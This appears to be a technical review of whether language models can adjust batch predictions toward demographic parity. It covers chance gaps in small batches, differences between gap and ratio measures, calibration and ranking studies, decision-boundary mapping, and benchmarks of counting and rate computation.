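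The direct test lacked a comparison with random flips, which the formula could supply. However, the formula assumes that predictions are equally accurate for everyone. If the predictor is right more often about women it labels negative than about other people, as seems likely on Adult, randomly flipping those women's labels would reduce accuracy by more than the formula gives.

Exact parity is impossible in many batches. With 23 men and 17 women, the two rates can be equal only if everyone or no one gets a positive label. With 24 men and 16 women, massaging cannot equalize the rates while keeping 16 positive labels in total, because it would have to flip M = 2.4 pairs of labels. Kamiran and Calders round up, which here would mean flipping 3 pairs and would put women's rate about 6 points above men's. An instruction to equalize the rates therefore needs a tolerance.

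### Gaps that arise by chance

Hardt and colleagues state that they ignore the effects of finite samples, and Kamiran and Calders assume that the user has enough data. Neither assumption holds for a batch of 40. Suppose a model labels 30% of men and 30% of women positive in the long run, so there is no disparity at all. In random batches of 24 men and 16 women, the gap has a variance of

0.3 × 0.7/24 + 0.3 × 0.7/16 = 0.0219,

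and therefore a standard deviation of about 15 points. By the usual normal approximation, about three batches in ten will have a gap of more than 15 points in one direction or the other. The instruction would tell the model to correct all of them.

The opposite error is also common. If the long-run rates are 0.50 for men and 0.25 for women, about a quarter of batches will have a gap under 15 points, and the model should leave those batches unchanged even though the long-run gap is 25 points.

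One small batch gives only an imprecise estimate of the disparity between groups. In the running example, the observed gap is 25 points, but the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to 54 points, so the batch is compatible with no underlying disparity. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) develops such intervals for demographic parity and other measures, and they widen as the sample shrinks. At this batch size, the interval itself is also rough. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that intervals from the bootstrap, a common method based on repeatedly resampling the data, are unreliable for extremely small samples.

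Most fairness audits overlook how many people they need, according to *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023). By the textbook formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of distinguishing rates of 0.45 and 0.30, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 160 people in each group, whereas a batch of 40 has 16 women.

Chance gaps matter because correcting them lowers accuracy. If 1,000 people are split into 25 batches and both groups have a long-run rate of 0.30, about eight batches will cross the threshold, with an average gap of roughly 23 points. Closing each gap takes three or four flips among the women, so the model would change nearly 30 labels in total, some up and some down, when there was no long-run disparity to correct. This lowers accuracy by about 0.3 points if the flipped people are 0.05 from the boundary, and by about 1.7 points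 if they are 0.3 from it.

One could reasonably object to treating the batch as a sample. If the 40 people are everyone the decision-maker will deal with, such as a bank branch's loan applicants for the month, then the gap in the batch is the actual gap among the people affected, and the decision-maker might want to close it whatever its cause. But in the direct test the batches were parts of a larger test set, and Cherepanova and colleagues report one parity ratio per dataset, so the gap in any single batch did not matter on its own.

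Correcting a real disparity batch by batch also loses more accuracy than correcting it across batches. For example, two batches like the running example might each need four more women labelled positive. One has eight negative-labelled women at 0.45, and in the other every negative-labelled woman is at 0.2. Correcting the batches separately loses an expected 2.8 correct labels out of 80, or 3.5 points of accuracy. A single cut-off across both would take all eight flips from the first batch and lose 1 point. Separate correction also means that a woman's label can depend on who else is in her batch.

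### A gap threshold and a ratio target

In the direct test, the model acts on the gap between the groups' positive rates, but the results are reported as ratios of those rates. If 50% of men and 40% of women have positive labels, the gap is 10 points, so the model should do nothing, and the parity ratio stays at 0.8. A user who wanted a ratio of 0.9 with the men's rate at 50% would need a threshold of 5 points. The same gap gives a lower ratio when positive labels are rarer, so no single threshold guarantees a given ratio.

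The ratio also depends on how the model narrows the gap. In the running example, flipping two women's labels to positive cuts the gap to 12.5 points and gives a ratio of 0.75. Flipping three men's labels to negative produces the same gap, but the rates are then 0.375 and 0.25, so the ratio is 0.67. Raising the lower rate improves the ratio more than lowering the higher rate by the same amount, even though both narrow the gap equally.

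The ratio also depends on which label counts as positive. If two groups receive positive labels at rates of 0.90 and 0.80, the ratio is 0.89, but their rates of negative labels are 0.10 and 0.20, a ratio of 0.5. The gap is 10 percentage points either way. Kamiran and Calders chose the gap as their measure, partly because its meaning is intuitive, but conceded that similar arguments support a ratio. Lipton and colleagues show that separate cut-offs for each group are optimal under either measure, although the cut-offs will differ between the two measures.

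Telling the model to act on the ratio would remove the mismatch, but the ratio is very unstable in small batches when positive labels are rare. If both groups have a long-run positive rate of 0.10, a batch with 16 women has no positive women nearly one time in five. The ratio is then zero if any man is positive, even though there is no underlying disparity.

Chance gaps and the mismatch between gap and ratio could both have contributed to the uneven results of the direct test, but nobody has tested either explanation. The selection rates for each batch, before and after correction, would provide much of the evidence needed. If chance gaps triggered many of the corrections, the corrected batches should include many in which women were ahead. If the mismatch mattered, many of the uncorrected batches should have low ratios.

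### Larger batches and running tallies

The simplest way to reduce chance gaps is to use a larger batch. The table uses the same normal approximation, with 60% men and 40% women in each batch and a threshold of 15 points.

| People in batch | Standard deviation of the gap, with both rates at 0.30 | Batches over the threshold with no real disparity | Batches under the threshold with true rates of 0.50 and 0.25 |
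|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | 31% | 25% |
| 100 | 9 points | 11% | 14% |
| 200 | 7 points | 2% | 7% |
| 400 | 5 points | 0.1% | 2% |

In a batch of 200 people, both kinds of mistake are fairly rare. A larger batch also has more borderline people to choose from, so each correction reduces accuracy less. But the model would have to label, count and revise 200 records in one prompt, and counting errors could cancel the benefit. Larger batches would also not fix the mismatch between gap and ratio.

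A running tally would allow the batches to stay small. The user, or a short program, would add each batch's counts to a total, and the model would correct its predictions only when the cumulative gap crossed the threshold. After five batches, the total would cover 200 people, and the gap would be about as steady as one measured on a single batch of 200. The gap would still be noisy over the first few batches, so it would make sense to hold off corrections until the total was large enough.

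Timing is a harder problem. Suppose the model has labeled 120 men and 80 women, with positive rates of 0.50 and 0.25. Closing the gap takes 20 more positive labels for women, but the next batch has only about 16 women. The model must either change earlier labels or spread the correction over several later batches. If earlier decisions are final, the model can correct the gap only by changing labels for people in later batches, including any men it switches from positive to negative.

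The user could avoid this by holding every decision until the model has labelled everyone. They could then compute one pair of selection rates, rank the people in each group by p, and flip labels from the top of the women's list and the bottom of the men's until the gap is small enough. This requires scores that are comparable across batches, which they might not be if the model ranks people only against others in their batch. With comparable scores, ordinary code can choose the flips by sorting and counting, without asking the model to revise anything.

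## Tests of the first skill: finding borderline cases

To flip the right labels, a model has to identify which of its predictions were borderline. Cherepanova and colleagues did not report which labels their models flipped, so the evidence on this skill comes from other experiments. In most of them, researchers ask a model for a probability or confidence level and compare it with the truth.

### Ranking and calibration

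Suppose the model has decided to change two women's labels from negative to positive. It only has to rank the negative-labelled women correctly and take the top two. If their true probabilities of being positive are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20, and the model scores them 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01, it still picks the right two.

Choosing between groups also requires calibration. In the previous section's example, raising two women and lowering three men loses an expected 0.5 correct labels, while raising four women loses 1.4. Now suppose the model's scores for men are all 0.2 too high. The three men score 0.75 instead of 0.55, so the first option appears to lose 1.7 correct labels, and the model raises four women instead. This loses nearly three times as many correct labels in expectation as the better option, even though the model ranks people perfectly within each group.

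AUC measures ranking. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort people into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the actual share of positives in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. An error of 0.25 means the scores are off by about 25 percentage points on average.

### Risk scores from census records

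The most relevant test is in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), which gave 17 models, with 2 to 141 billion parameters, five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. Two of the tasks were national versions of ACS Income and ACS Coverage. Each prompt contained a description of the survey, one person's attributes and a question with two lettered answers. The score came from the probabilities the model assigned to the two letters, averaged over both orders of the answers because models tend to favour one answer position. In a second version, the model had to state the probability as a number between 0 and 1.

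On income, 14 of the 17 language models, given no labelled examples, ranked people better than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million records, but their calibration was much worse. The table shows three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests, as chatbots are) and XGBoost, which had a large training set for each task. Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from letter probabilities and the second from asking the model for a number.

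| Task | Model | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | GPT-4o mini | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.24 → 0.05 |
| Income | Llama 3 70B | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.27 → 0.25 |
| Income | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.11 |
| Income | XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Public insurance | GPT-4o mini | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
| Public insurance | Llama 3 70B | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| Public insurance | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.24 → 0.04 |
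| Public insurance | XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Change of address | GPT-4o mini | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.26 → 0.22 |
| Change of address | Llama 3 70B | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.20 → 0.05 |
| Change of address | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.40 → 0.05 |
| Change of address | XGBoost | 0.74 | 0.00 |

Asking GPT-4o mini for a number cut its calibration error on income from 0.24 to 0.05. That is a very good result, but the model's error on the other four tasks was between 0.10 and 0.23. At least one model was well calibrated on each task, but which one varied, so a user would need some labelled data to choose one.

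Good calibration also doesn't imply good ranking. On change of address, Llama 3 70B's stated probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.05, but its AUC of 0.52 was barely better than guessing. A model can get this result by giving everyone a score near the overall rate. The instruction-tuned Gemma 7B had the opposite problem on income. It ranked people well (AUC 0.84) but gave nearly everyone a high score, so its calibration error was 0.61.

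These results suggest that Llama 3 70B, one of the two models in the direct test of self-refinement, could rank people fairly well by likely income but less well by likely insurance. Poor ranking would make its flips on ACS Coverage less accurate, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the gap between men and women widened, because the gap depends on how many labels change in each group, not on which people's labels change.

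Instruction tuning also changes what a score near 0.5 means. Before tuning, scores clustered around 0.5, and afterwards many were close to 0 or 1. The two versions of Llama 3 70B had the same AUC on income, but the untuned one was underconfident by 7 points on average and the tuned one overconfident by 22. A fixed margin around 0.5, as in reject option classification, would probably include a large share of people with the untuned version and far fewer with the tuned one. Taking the closest few people in rank order avoids this problem.

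Asking for a number also has a drawback. The models gave only a few distinct values, which left many people tied. Cruz and colleagues suggest that these ties may explain the small drop in AUC.

Even a high AUC is only indirect evidence that a model can find borderline cases. AUC covers all pairs of positive and negative people, including many easy ones, such as a surgeon and a part-time cashier. Self-refinement depends on how the model ranks a few people in the middle of one group, and a model with a high overall AUC could still rank those people poorly.

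### Other tables

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 316 tasks from 31 tables on subjects such as finance, medicine and transport. Ranking on the 31 main tasks improved with model size, from an average AUC of 0.66 for Mistral 7B to 0.77 for GPT-4o. Calibration was again poor, with a median error of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B.

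A model's scores for a task were often nearly all too high or nearly all too low. If they are 0.2 too high, a negative-labelled woman with a score of 0.49 has a true probability of 0.29 of being positive. Flipping her label then reduces the expected number of correct labels by 0.42, but the model's score implies a reduction of only 0.02. She may still be the best woman to flip, if the other negative-labelled women are even less likely to be positive.

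Ren and colleagues also checked whether predictions with scores near 0 or 1 were right more often than those near 0.5. This comes close to testing the skill of finding borderline cases. The AUC for separating right predictions from wrong ones ranged from about 0.4, which is worse than guessing, to nearly 0.9. It was highest on tasks where the model predicted the outcome well.

A model's success on one task is a weak predictor of its success on another, even within the same table. For GPT-4o mini, differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUC, and the rest was between columns of the same table. A model that gives everyone similar scores is probably ranking them badly, and checking the spread of scores doesn't require labels. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.84 on tasks where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 over all tasks.

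The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and no known study has repeated either test on a 2026 model, so the calibration figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Fragmented boundaries

The phrase "near the decision boundary" suggests a single line with positive cases on one side and negative cases on the other. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) tested whether language models separate cases this way. They put 128 labelled points in a prompt, each a pair of numbers, and asked for the label of a new point. They repeated this for every point on a 50-by-50 grid to map where a model's answer changed.

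The tests covered open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Even when a straight line separated the two classes, every model's map of predicted labels was fragmented, with patches of one label inside the region of the other. Larger models were usually more accurate but did not have clearly smoother boundaries. Adding examples also raised accuracy without removing the patches.

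With a smooth boundary, a person near it is borderline in two senses. A small change to the record would flip the label, and the predicted probability is close to 0.5. With a fragmented boundary, a person can be borderline in one sense but not the other. A man in a small positive patch might lose his positive label if he were a year older, although a sensible predictor would put him well on the negative side. If there are many patches, many people are close to an edge, so a model that looked for borderline people by checking whose label would change with a slightly different record could flip the wrong ones. Probabilities are a safer guide, provided they rank people well.

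The maps also changed when Zhao and colleagues reordered the examples or renamed the labels. Storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision flipped labels mainly where the probabilities were close to even. In self-refinement, a user might be able to use this instability by running the same batch several times with the people in a different order each time and treating the labels that change as borderline, though this would require more model calls.

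Later results are mixed. *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model trained further on real tables still drew a jagged boundary, somewhat like that of a method that copies the label of the nearest example. On 20 two-dimensional tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6's majority-vote labels agreed with those of a Gaussian process, a standard smooth method, on 91.6% of grid points, and most disagreements were near the boundary. However, taking a majority vote would hide some one-off patches. On real tables with more columns, none of 252 conventional models matched more than 64.8% of Claude's predictions, so the shape of its boundary there is unknown.

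Garnelo and Czarnecki also asked Claude to explain the rule it was using. The stated rule did not match the data in 14 of the 20 tasks, including four where its predictions were mostly right. A model's explanation that it flipped a woman's label because her hours were close to a cut-off is therefore weak evidence of how it chose her.

All these maps come from labelled examples, and most use numbers that don't represent anything. Self-refinement uses written guidance and columns such as occupation and education. These might produce smoother boundaries, but nobody has mapped them.

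### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Users can't see the probabilities behind many commercial models' predictions, so they have to ask the model how confident it is. With two possible labels, the answer converts into a probability. For example, 60% confidence in a negative label means a predicted 40% chance that the person is positive.

Reasoning models seem to be better at expressing their confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, the calibration error was 0.129 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.042 for a reasoning model built from it, although their accuracy was about the same. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose only from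 0.77 to 0.78 for this pair, but it rose from 0.68 to 0.78 for a pair based on GLM-4.

The Qwen-based reasoning model rarely stated a confidence below 55%. This is a fault on trivia questions, where a guess can easily have a 10% chance of being right. It matters less for a choice between two labels, because a model with less than 50% confidence in one label should give the other. Finding borderline cases depends on whether the model states 50% to 60% confidence for the right people, which trivia questions can't test.

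Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give a reason to doubt that better calibration brings better ranking. They sampled answers to maths problems from three small recent models and found that stated confidence clustered on a few high values, even for wrong answers. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for accurate confidence. Its calibration error fell, but it got no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The training can only reinforce values the model already states, so the model mostly switched between a few of them. An extra stage of training on a wide range of confidence values improved both calibration and ranking.

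More reasoning can also make calibration worse. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models on problems designed to mislead, and warns against generalising from it. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning level. Moving from low to high reasoning raised o3-mini's calibration error on these questions by 7 points and Claude's by 2. But because the answers were all wrong, any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration. If confidence in right answers rose by the same amount, the ranking of answers by confidence would not change.

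These experiments mostly use questions with a definite answer, which a good enough model could give with certainty. In the census income task, however, the listed facts probably don't determine many people's incomes, since XGBoost classified 82% of people correctly after training on 1.5 million records. A reasoning model could become certain of a prediction by reasoning about it, even when the person's record doesn't determine the answer.

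Two studies of numerical estimates measure something closer to this kind of uncertainty. *OpenEstimate* (2025) used real data on subjects including health and company finance. Larger models and reasoning models tended to be better calibrated, but the ranking varied by subject. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 points when language models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Those prompts included results for comparable agents, whereas a self-refinement prompt doesn't include true outcomes for comparable people.

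A model's internal activity may also be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, almost unrelated to the internal signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the confidence signal to match the accuracy signal greatly improved calibration. Users of closed commercial models can't do this because it requires access to the model's internals.

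### Calibration by group

Miscalibration matters most for self-refinement when it differs between groups, because the model's scores are then misleading about which group's labels can be flipped with less loss of accuracy. Cruz and colleagues found such differences by race on the income task. The largest was in the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B, which scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. If its scores for Asian people were correct, a Black person with a true probability of 0.45 would score about 0.28. Flipping that person's label would then appear to reduce the expected number of correct labels by 0.44 instead of 0.1.

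Most of the other models had smaller differences, and in some untuned models the bias went the other way. Cruz and colleagues suggest a partial explanation: instruction-tuned models exaggerate the scores of likely high earners, which favours groups with more high earners. If this is right, women's scores on income tasks would tend to be too low relative to men's. No known study has tested this by reporting language models' calibration on these tables separately for men and women.

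Newer models still show group differences. *Calibrated? Not for Everyone* (2026) added details about patients' sexual orientation or religion to medical questions. Calibration got worse in most models, and even GPT-5.1, the most robust, was significantly less well calibrated when the prompt described the patient as homosexual. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models to answer questions as people of different races, genders and ages. GPT-4o's confidence was nearly uniform across roles, while Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 were underconfident in all of them. This role-playing study is weaker evidence for table prediction, where the group belongs to the person being judged.

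### Confidence inside a batch

In self-refinement, the model judges its confidence after it has labelled 40 people, with all the records and labels in view. No known experiment has measured confidence under these conditions. The timing alone could make a difference. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before answering that it can solve the problem from its confidence afterwards that its particular answer is right, and self-refinement needs the second kind.

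A model may be overconfident in labels it has already given. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own earlier response or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for answers presented as the model's own, depending on how they asked. When asked for a percentage, Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident in these answers, and Llama 3.1 70B only 1.5. If confidence rose equally for every label, the ranking would not change, but if it rose more for doubtful labels, borderline people would be harder to find. A user could try the study's remedy by pasting the first-stage labels into a new message as if they came from someone else.

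Showing the model everyone together might also help, because it can then compare people directly. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, note that GPT-4 gave the same confidence, 0.9, to half of all questions in earlier tests. They instead showed models two questions with their answers, asked which answer the model was more sure of, and combined many such choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. Across five models and 14 sets of questions, this ranking was on average 3.5% better than separate scores at setting aside likely errors.

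Such comparisons work well for choosing whose label to flip within a group. In the running example, the 12 negative-labelled women form 66 pairs, few enough to compare them all. The resulting ranking would not show whether it is better to raise the next woman's label or lower the next man's, because that depends on calibrated probabilities.

A direct test would need only small additions to the original experiment. After the model labels each batch of 40, it would state a probability for every person, and the researchers would measure AUC and calibration separately for men and women. They could then give the fairness instruction and check whether the model flips the labels it had rated least certain. Scoring the same people one at a time would show whether batching makes the probabilities better or worse.

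## Tests of the second skill: counting and computing group rates

After a model labels a batch, it has to count the positive labels in each group. In the running example, 12 of 24 men and 4 of 16 women have positive labels, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the model counts two positive women too many, it gets a women's rate of 0.375 instead of 0.25. It then computes a gap of 12.5 points, which is under the 15-point threshold, so it leaves the batch unchanged.

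The table gives worked examples of several such mistakes. The examples assume that the model uses its own counts both to decide whether the gap exceeds 15 points and, if it does, to raise women's labels until the rates match as closely as possible.

| Counting mistake | Gap by the model's count | Women raised | Women's true rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 points | 4 | 0.50 |
| Two positive women too many | 12.5 points | 0 | 0.25 |
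| Two positive women too few | 37.5 points | 6 | 0.63 |
| One positive woman counted as a man | 32 points | 5 | 0.56 |
| All four counts rounded to the nearest five | 7 points | 0 | 0.25 |

Mistakes in counting a group's members matter less. Counting 17 women instead of 16 changes their rate by less than two percentage points. If the model misses the same share of a group's members as of its positive labels, the rate is still right.

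The procedure needs four counts (men, women, positive men and positive women). If each is right 96% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right in 85% of batches. In a test set of 25 batches, about four batches would have at least one wrong count. After flipping labels, the model also has to count again to check whether it has finished.

### Many easy items in one prompt

The most detailed evidence on batches comes from *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, Cardiff University, 2026). The study tested sixteen models on eight tasks, each of which required a simple judgement about every item and a total across the items. In seven tasks, the models counted items, such as positive film reviews, odd numbers or paragraphs in English. In the eighth, they solved easy additions and subtractions and summed the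 answers.

The researchers wanted to measure how well models combine results across items, not how hard the individual items are. They first gave the items one at a time to a comparison set of models and kept only those that every model got right. They then built prompts of 2 to 2,000 items, with five random samples at each size, and marked an answer correct only if the total was exactly right.

The success rate fell slightly between about 20 and 100 items, dropped noticeably above 200, and was below 20% at 2,000. The tested sizes nearest to a batch of 40 are 20 and 50. With fewer than 50 items, every task except arithmetic had an average success rate above 60%, so the total could be wrong in up to four prompts out of ten, even though each item was easy. However, the average includes both strong and weak models, and a total that is off by one counts as a failure, just like a total that is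 off by twenty.

The number of items mattered more than the length of the prompt. Chen and colleagues more than doubled the length of the items by adding irrelevant sentences, and success barely changed. Among prompts with the same number of items, longer ones were not reliably worse. For a fairness batch, this suggests that adding people makes counting harder but adding columns has little effect. This is a reason against using larger batches, even though they would make chance gaps rarer, because counting began to fail noticeably at about 200 items.

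In a second version of the experiment, the models had to write down their answer for every item before giving the total. This separates errors in judging the items from errors in combining those judgements into a total. Above 100 items, roughly 25% to 45% of failures had both kinds of error, and combining the items remained difficult whether or not the models had judged them correctly. The ranking of the models stayed about the same when they wrote out their item answers.

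In self-refinement, the main risk is that the model gets the total wrong, because each person's gender is in the record and the label is the model's own prediction. A wrong prediction makes the batch less accurate, but the model can still count it correctly. Errors on individual items do matter in the earlier step, when the model labels 40 people together. Llama 3.3 70B got at least one item wrong in 36% of prompts, averaged over all sizes, although it had answered each of those items correctly when given it alone. But Garnelo and Czarnecki saw almost no change in accuracy when they split their test sets, so the accuracy lost by labelling people together probably depends on the model and the task.

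### Reasoning against size

Cherepanova and colleagues assumed that self-refinement needs a large model. For counting, the Cardiff results suggest that training in reasoning matters more than size. The table gives success rates averaged over all tasks and sizes. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process any one piece of text. In many recent models, they are a small fraction of the total.

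| Model | Reasoning model | Active parameters | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 37 billion | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 37 billion | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Yes | 22 billion | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | No | 22 billion | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 3.6 billion | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | No | 70 billion | 39.0% |

The first four rows form two pairs of closely related models of equal size, and in each pair the reasoning model leads by about 30 points. Size can't explain these gaps, though other differences in the models' training could contribute. gpt-oss-20b beats Llama 3.3 by 22 points with about a twentieth as many active parameters. The best scores, 81.8% for GPT-5 and 80.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, also belong to reasoning models.

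These averages cover prompts of 2 to 2,000 items, so most of the 30 points could come from prompts far larger than a fairness batch. They still limit how well a model could have done on small prompts. Each model faced 77 combinations of task and size, because seven tasks had ten sizes each and the news task, with its long articles, had seven. In 40 of the 77, the prompt held 50 items or fewer. Llama 3.3's 39% amounts to about 30 successes, so even if all of them were on small prompts, it failed a quarter of those prompts. Five of the 40 were arithmetic, and if it failed all five, it still failed at least one in seven of the small counting prompts. The same limit applies to DeepSeek V3 and, very nearly, to Qwen3-Instruct. DeepSeek R1 had about 52 successes, so it could have been right on every small prompt, but the average doesn't show whether it was.

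Llama 3.3 70B is a later version of Llama 3 70B, the model used in the direct test of self-refinement. The older model therefore probably miscounted some of its batches.

Reasoning improves performance, but accuracy still declines as the number of items grows. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, asked models to count events in the logs of AI agents. With the whole log in view, Qwen3-32B answered the same counting question correctly for every log when there were an average of 14 events to count, and for 80% of logs when the average was 53. Accuracy on a broader set of questions about such logs also declined as the number of events grew, including for larger models, for reasoning models, and with prompts that told the model to list the steps.

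Asking an ordinary model to think step by step is also a weak substitute for training it to reason. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought on 174 questions that depended on a statistic such as the number of distinct users in a log. Judging by the reported gains, chain-of-thought helped a Qwen model by about 2 points and hurt Gemma 4 by about 7. These questions are harder than a fairness count in one respect, because the model has to recognise repeated identities and count each only once.

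### Scores on Oolong

The usual benchmark for this ability in recent models is *Oolong* (2025). In its synthetic half, models read many small classification items joined into one long document and answer questions about the whole, such as how often a category occurs. The table gives scores out of 100 at three document lengths, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
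|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 |
| o3 | 87 | 63 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71 | 48 | 39 |

A batch of 40 people with ten short fields each is probably only a few thousand tokens long, so the first column of results is the relevant one, and it may even understate how well a model would do. In that column, the best model still loses 9 points. The model has to classify the items as well as count them, so some of the loss comes from classification errors.

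Smaller open models do worse. On the synthetic half of Oolong, *TrajLong* (2026) reports scores of 68 for gpt-oss-120b, 52 for Qwen3-14B and 41 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two stages of further training raised Qwen3-14B's score by 6 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 12.5, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B the second stage alone, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, added 11 points. In October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still described the benchmark as unsaturated by frontier models. No known study has reported Oolong scores for the strongest models released since then.

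### What is being counted

Counting seems to be a solved problem for very simple lists. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models three solved examples, then a list of up to 20 letters or words, and asked how many items it contained. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion version 96% and the 9-billion version 100%, all without writing any reasoning.

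Models counted much less accurately in two other studies. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, introduced WhatCounts, a test in which a model counts the entries in a list of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. The model must count every entry, no entry repeats, and vertical bars separate the entries. The lists held 7 to 17, 85 to 115, or 550 to 650 entries. Accuracy depended on the kind of entry, although it should not have. The gap between the best and worst kinds was 41 points for o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The models that counted best overall had the largest gaps.

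Ríos-García and colleagues still found the differences when they gave every kind of list the same number of tokens, named the separator in the prompt, or put tags around each entry. Raising o3's reasoning effort hardly changed its accuracy and tended to widen the differences.

In *OpenQlaw*, Pandey, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested counting as part of a system for analysing microscope images. They gave Qwen3-VL-32B a list of objects that another model had located, each with four coordinates, and asked it how many there were. Its count was exactly right in 40% of trials with the original text and 42% with a structured record. Accuracy fell sharply beyond about 15 objects. With 16 to 20 objects, it was 31% for the text and 15% for the record.

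One Qwen model with 9 billion parameters counts 20 letters perfectly, while another with 32 billion usually fails on 20 sets of coordinates. The models are from different generations, and only the first had solved examples. But WhatCounts held the instructions and list lengths constant, and the content still mattered, so the difference between a letter and a row of coordinates probably also explains part of the gap. A person's record with ten columns is more like the coordinates. If the model first reduces each record to a short entry such as "woman, positive", the batch becomes more like the list of letters. This should help, though nobody has tested it on a fairness batch.

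The finding on reasoning effort may not contradict the Cardiff pairs, because the two comparisons are different. Ríos-García and colleagues compared less reasoning with more in o3, which is a reasoning model at every setting, while the Cardiff pairs compare models trained to reason with models that were not. Two of the three list lengths in WhatCounts are also far above 40, and a model may not go through 600 entries one by one even when it has room to do so. But length does not fully explain the errors, because accuracy was already mediocre on the shortest lists for the kinds of entry that o3 and the other models counted worst.

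Wrong counts are often round numbers. In WhatCounts, more than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten. In a pilot of the microscope system, 43% of all counts were multiples of five, compared with about 20% expected by chance. In one trial, the model reported 100 objects for a list of 97. This suggests that models estimate when a list gets long. A model is less likely to estimate a count as small as 4 positive women than a count of 97, so the rounding error in the first table is a risk mainly for larger batches.

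Ríos-García and colleagues had models count lists of only men's names or only women's names, and found no consistent difference. If miscounts are equally likely for both groups, they should partly cancel over many batches. Miscounts would then be a weak explanation for why both models in the direct test moved further from parity on ACS Coverage.

### From counts to a gap

A fairness check also requires computing rates and comparing them. Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026) come closest to testing this in *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*. They gave models between 10 and 1,000 social media posts and asked 470 questions of four types: whether a category occurs at all, how many posts belong to it, what percentage that is, and how it compares with another category or a fixed share. One question asks whether the proportion of negative posts is below 30%, which is nearly the form of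 a disparity threshold.

On the simplest datasets, commercial models had an F1 score of 0.89 on questions about whether a category occurs and 0.55 on comparisons. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Always giving the same answer scored about 0.34 across the yes-or-no questions. On percentages, Llama 3.3 70B did worse than a constant guess on all eight datasets, with about twice the error. It also did worse than a constant guess on counts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite beat the constant guess for percentages on seven of the eight datasets.

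Shi and colleagues made the test harsh on purpose. The models had to answer with only a "yes", number or percentage and no reasoning, and the posts were hard to classify. Most models also did best with 10 to 50 posts, so averages over all sizes understate what they can do with 40. The results are a better guide to what happens when a model states a rate without writing out the counts behind it. In the direct test, the example prompt asked for the two proportions but not the counts, so a model could have answered this way.

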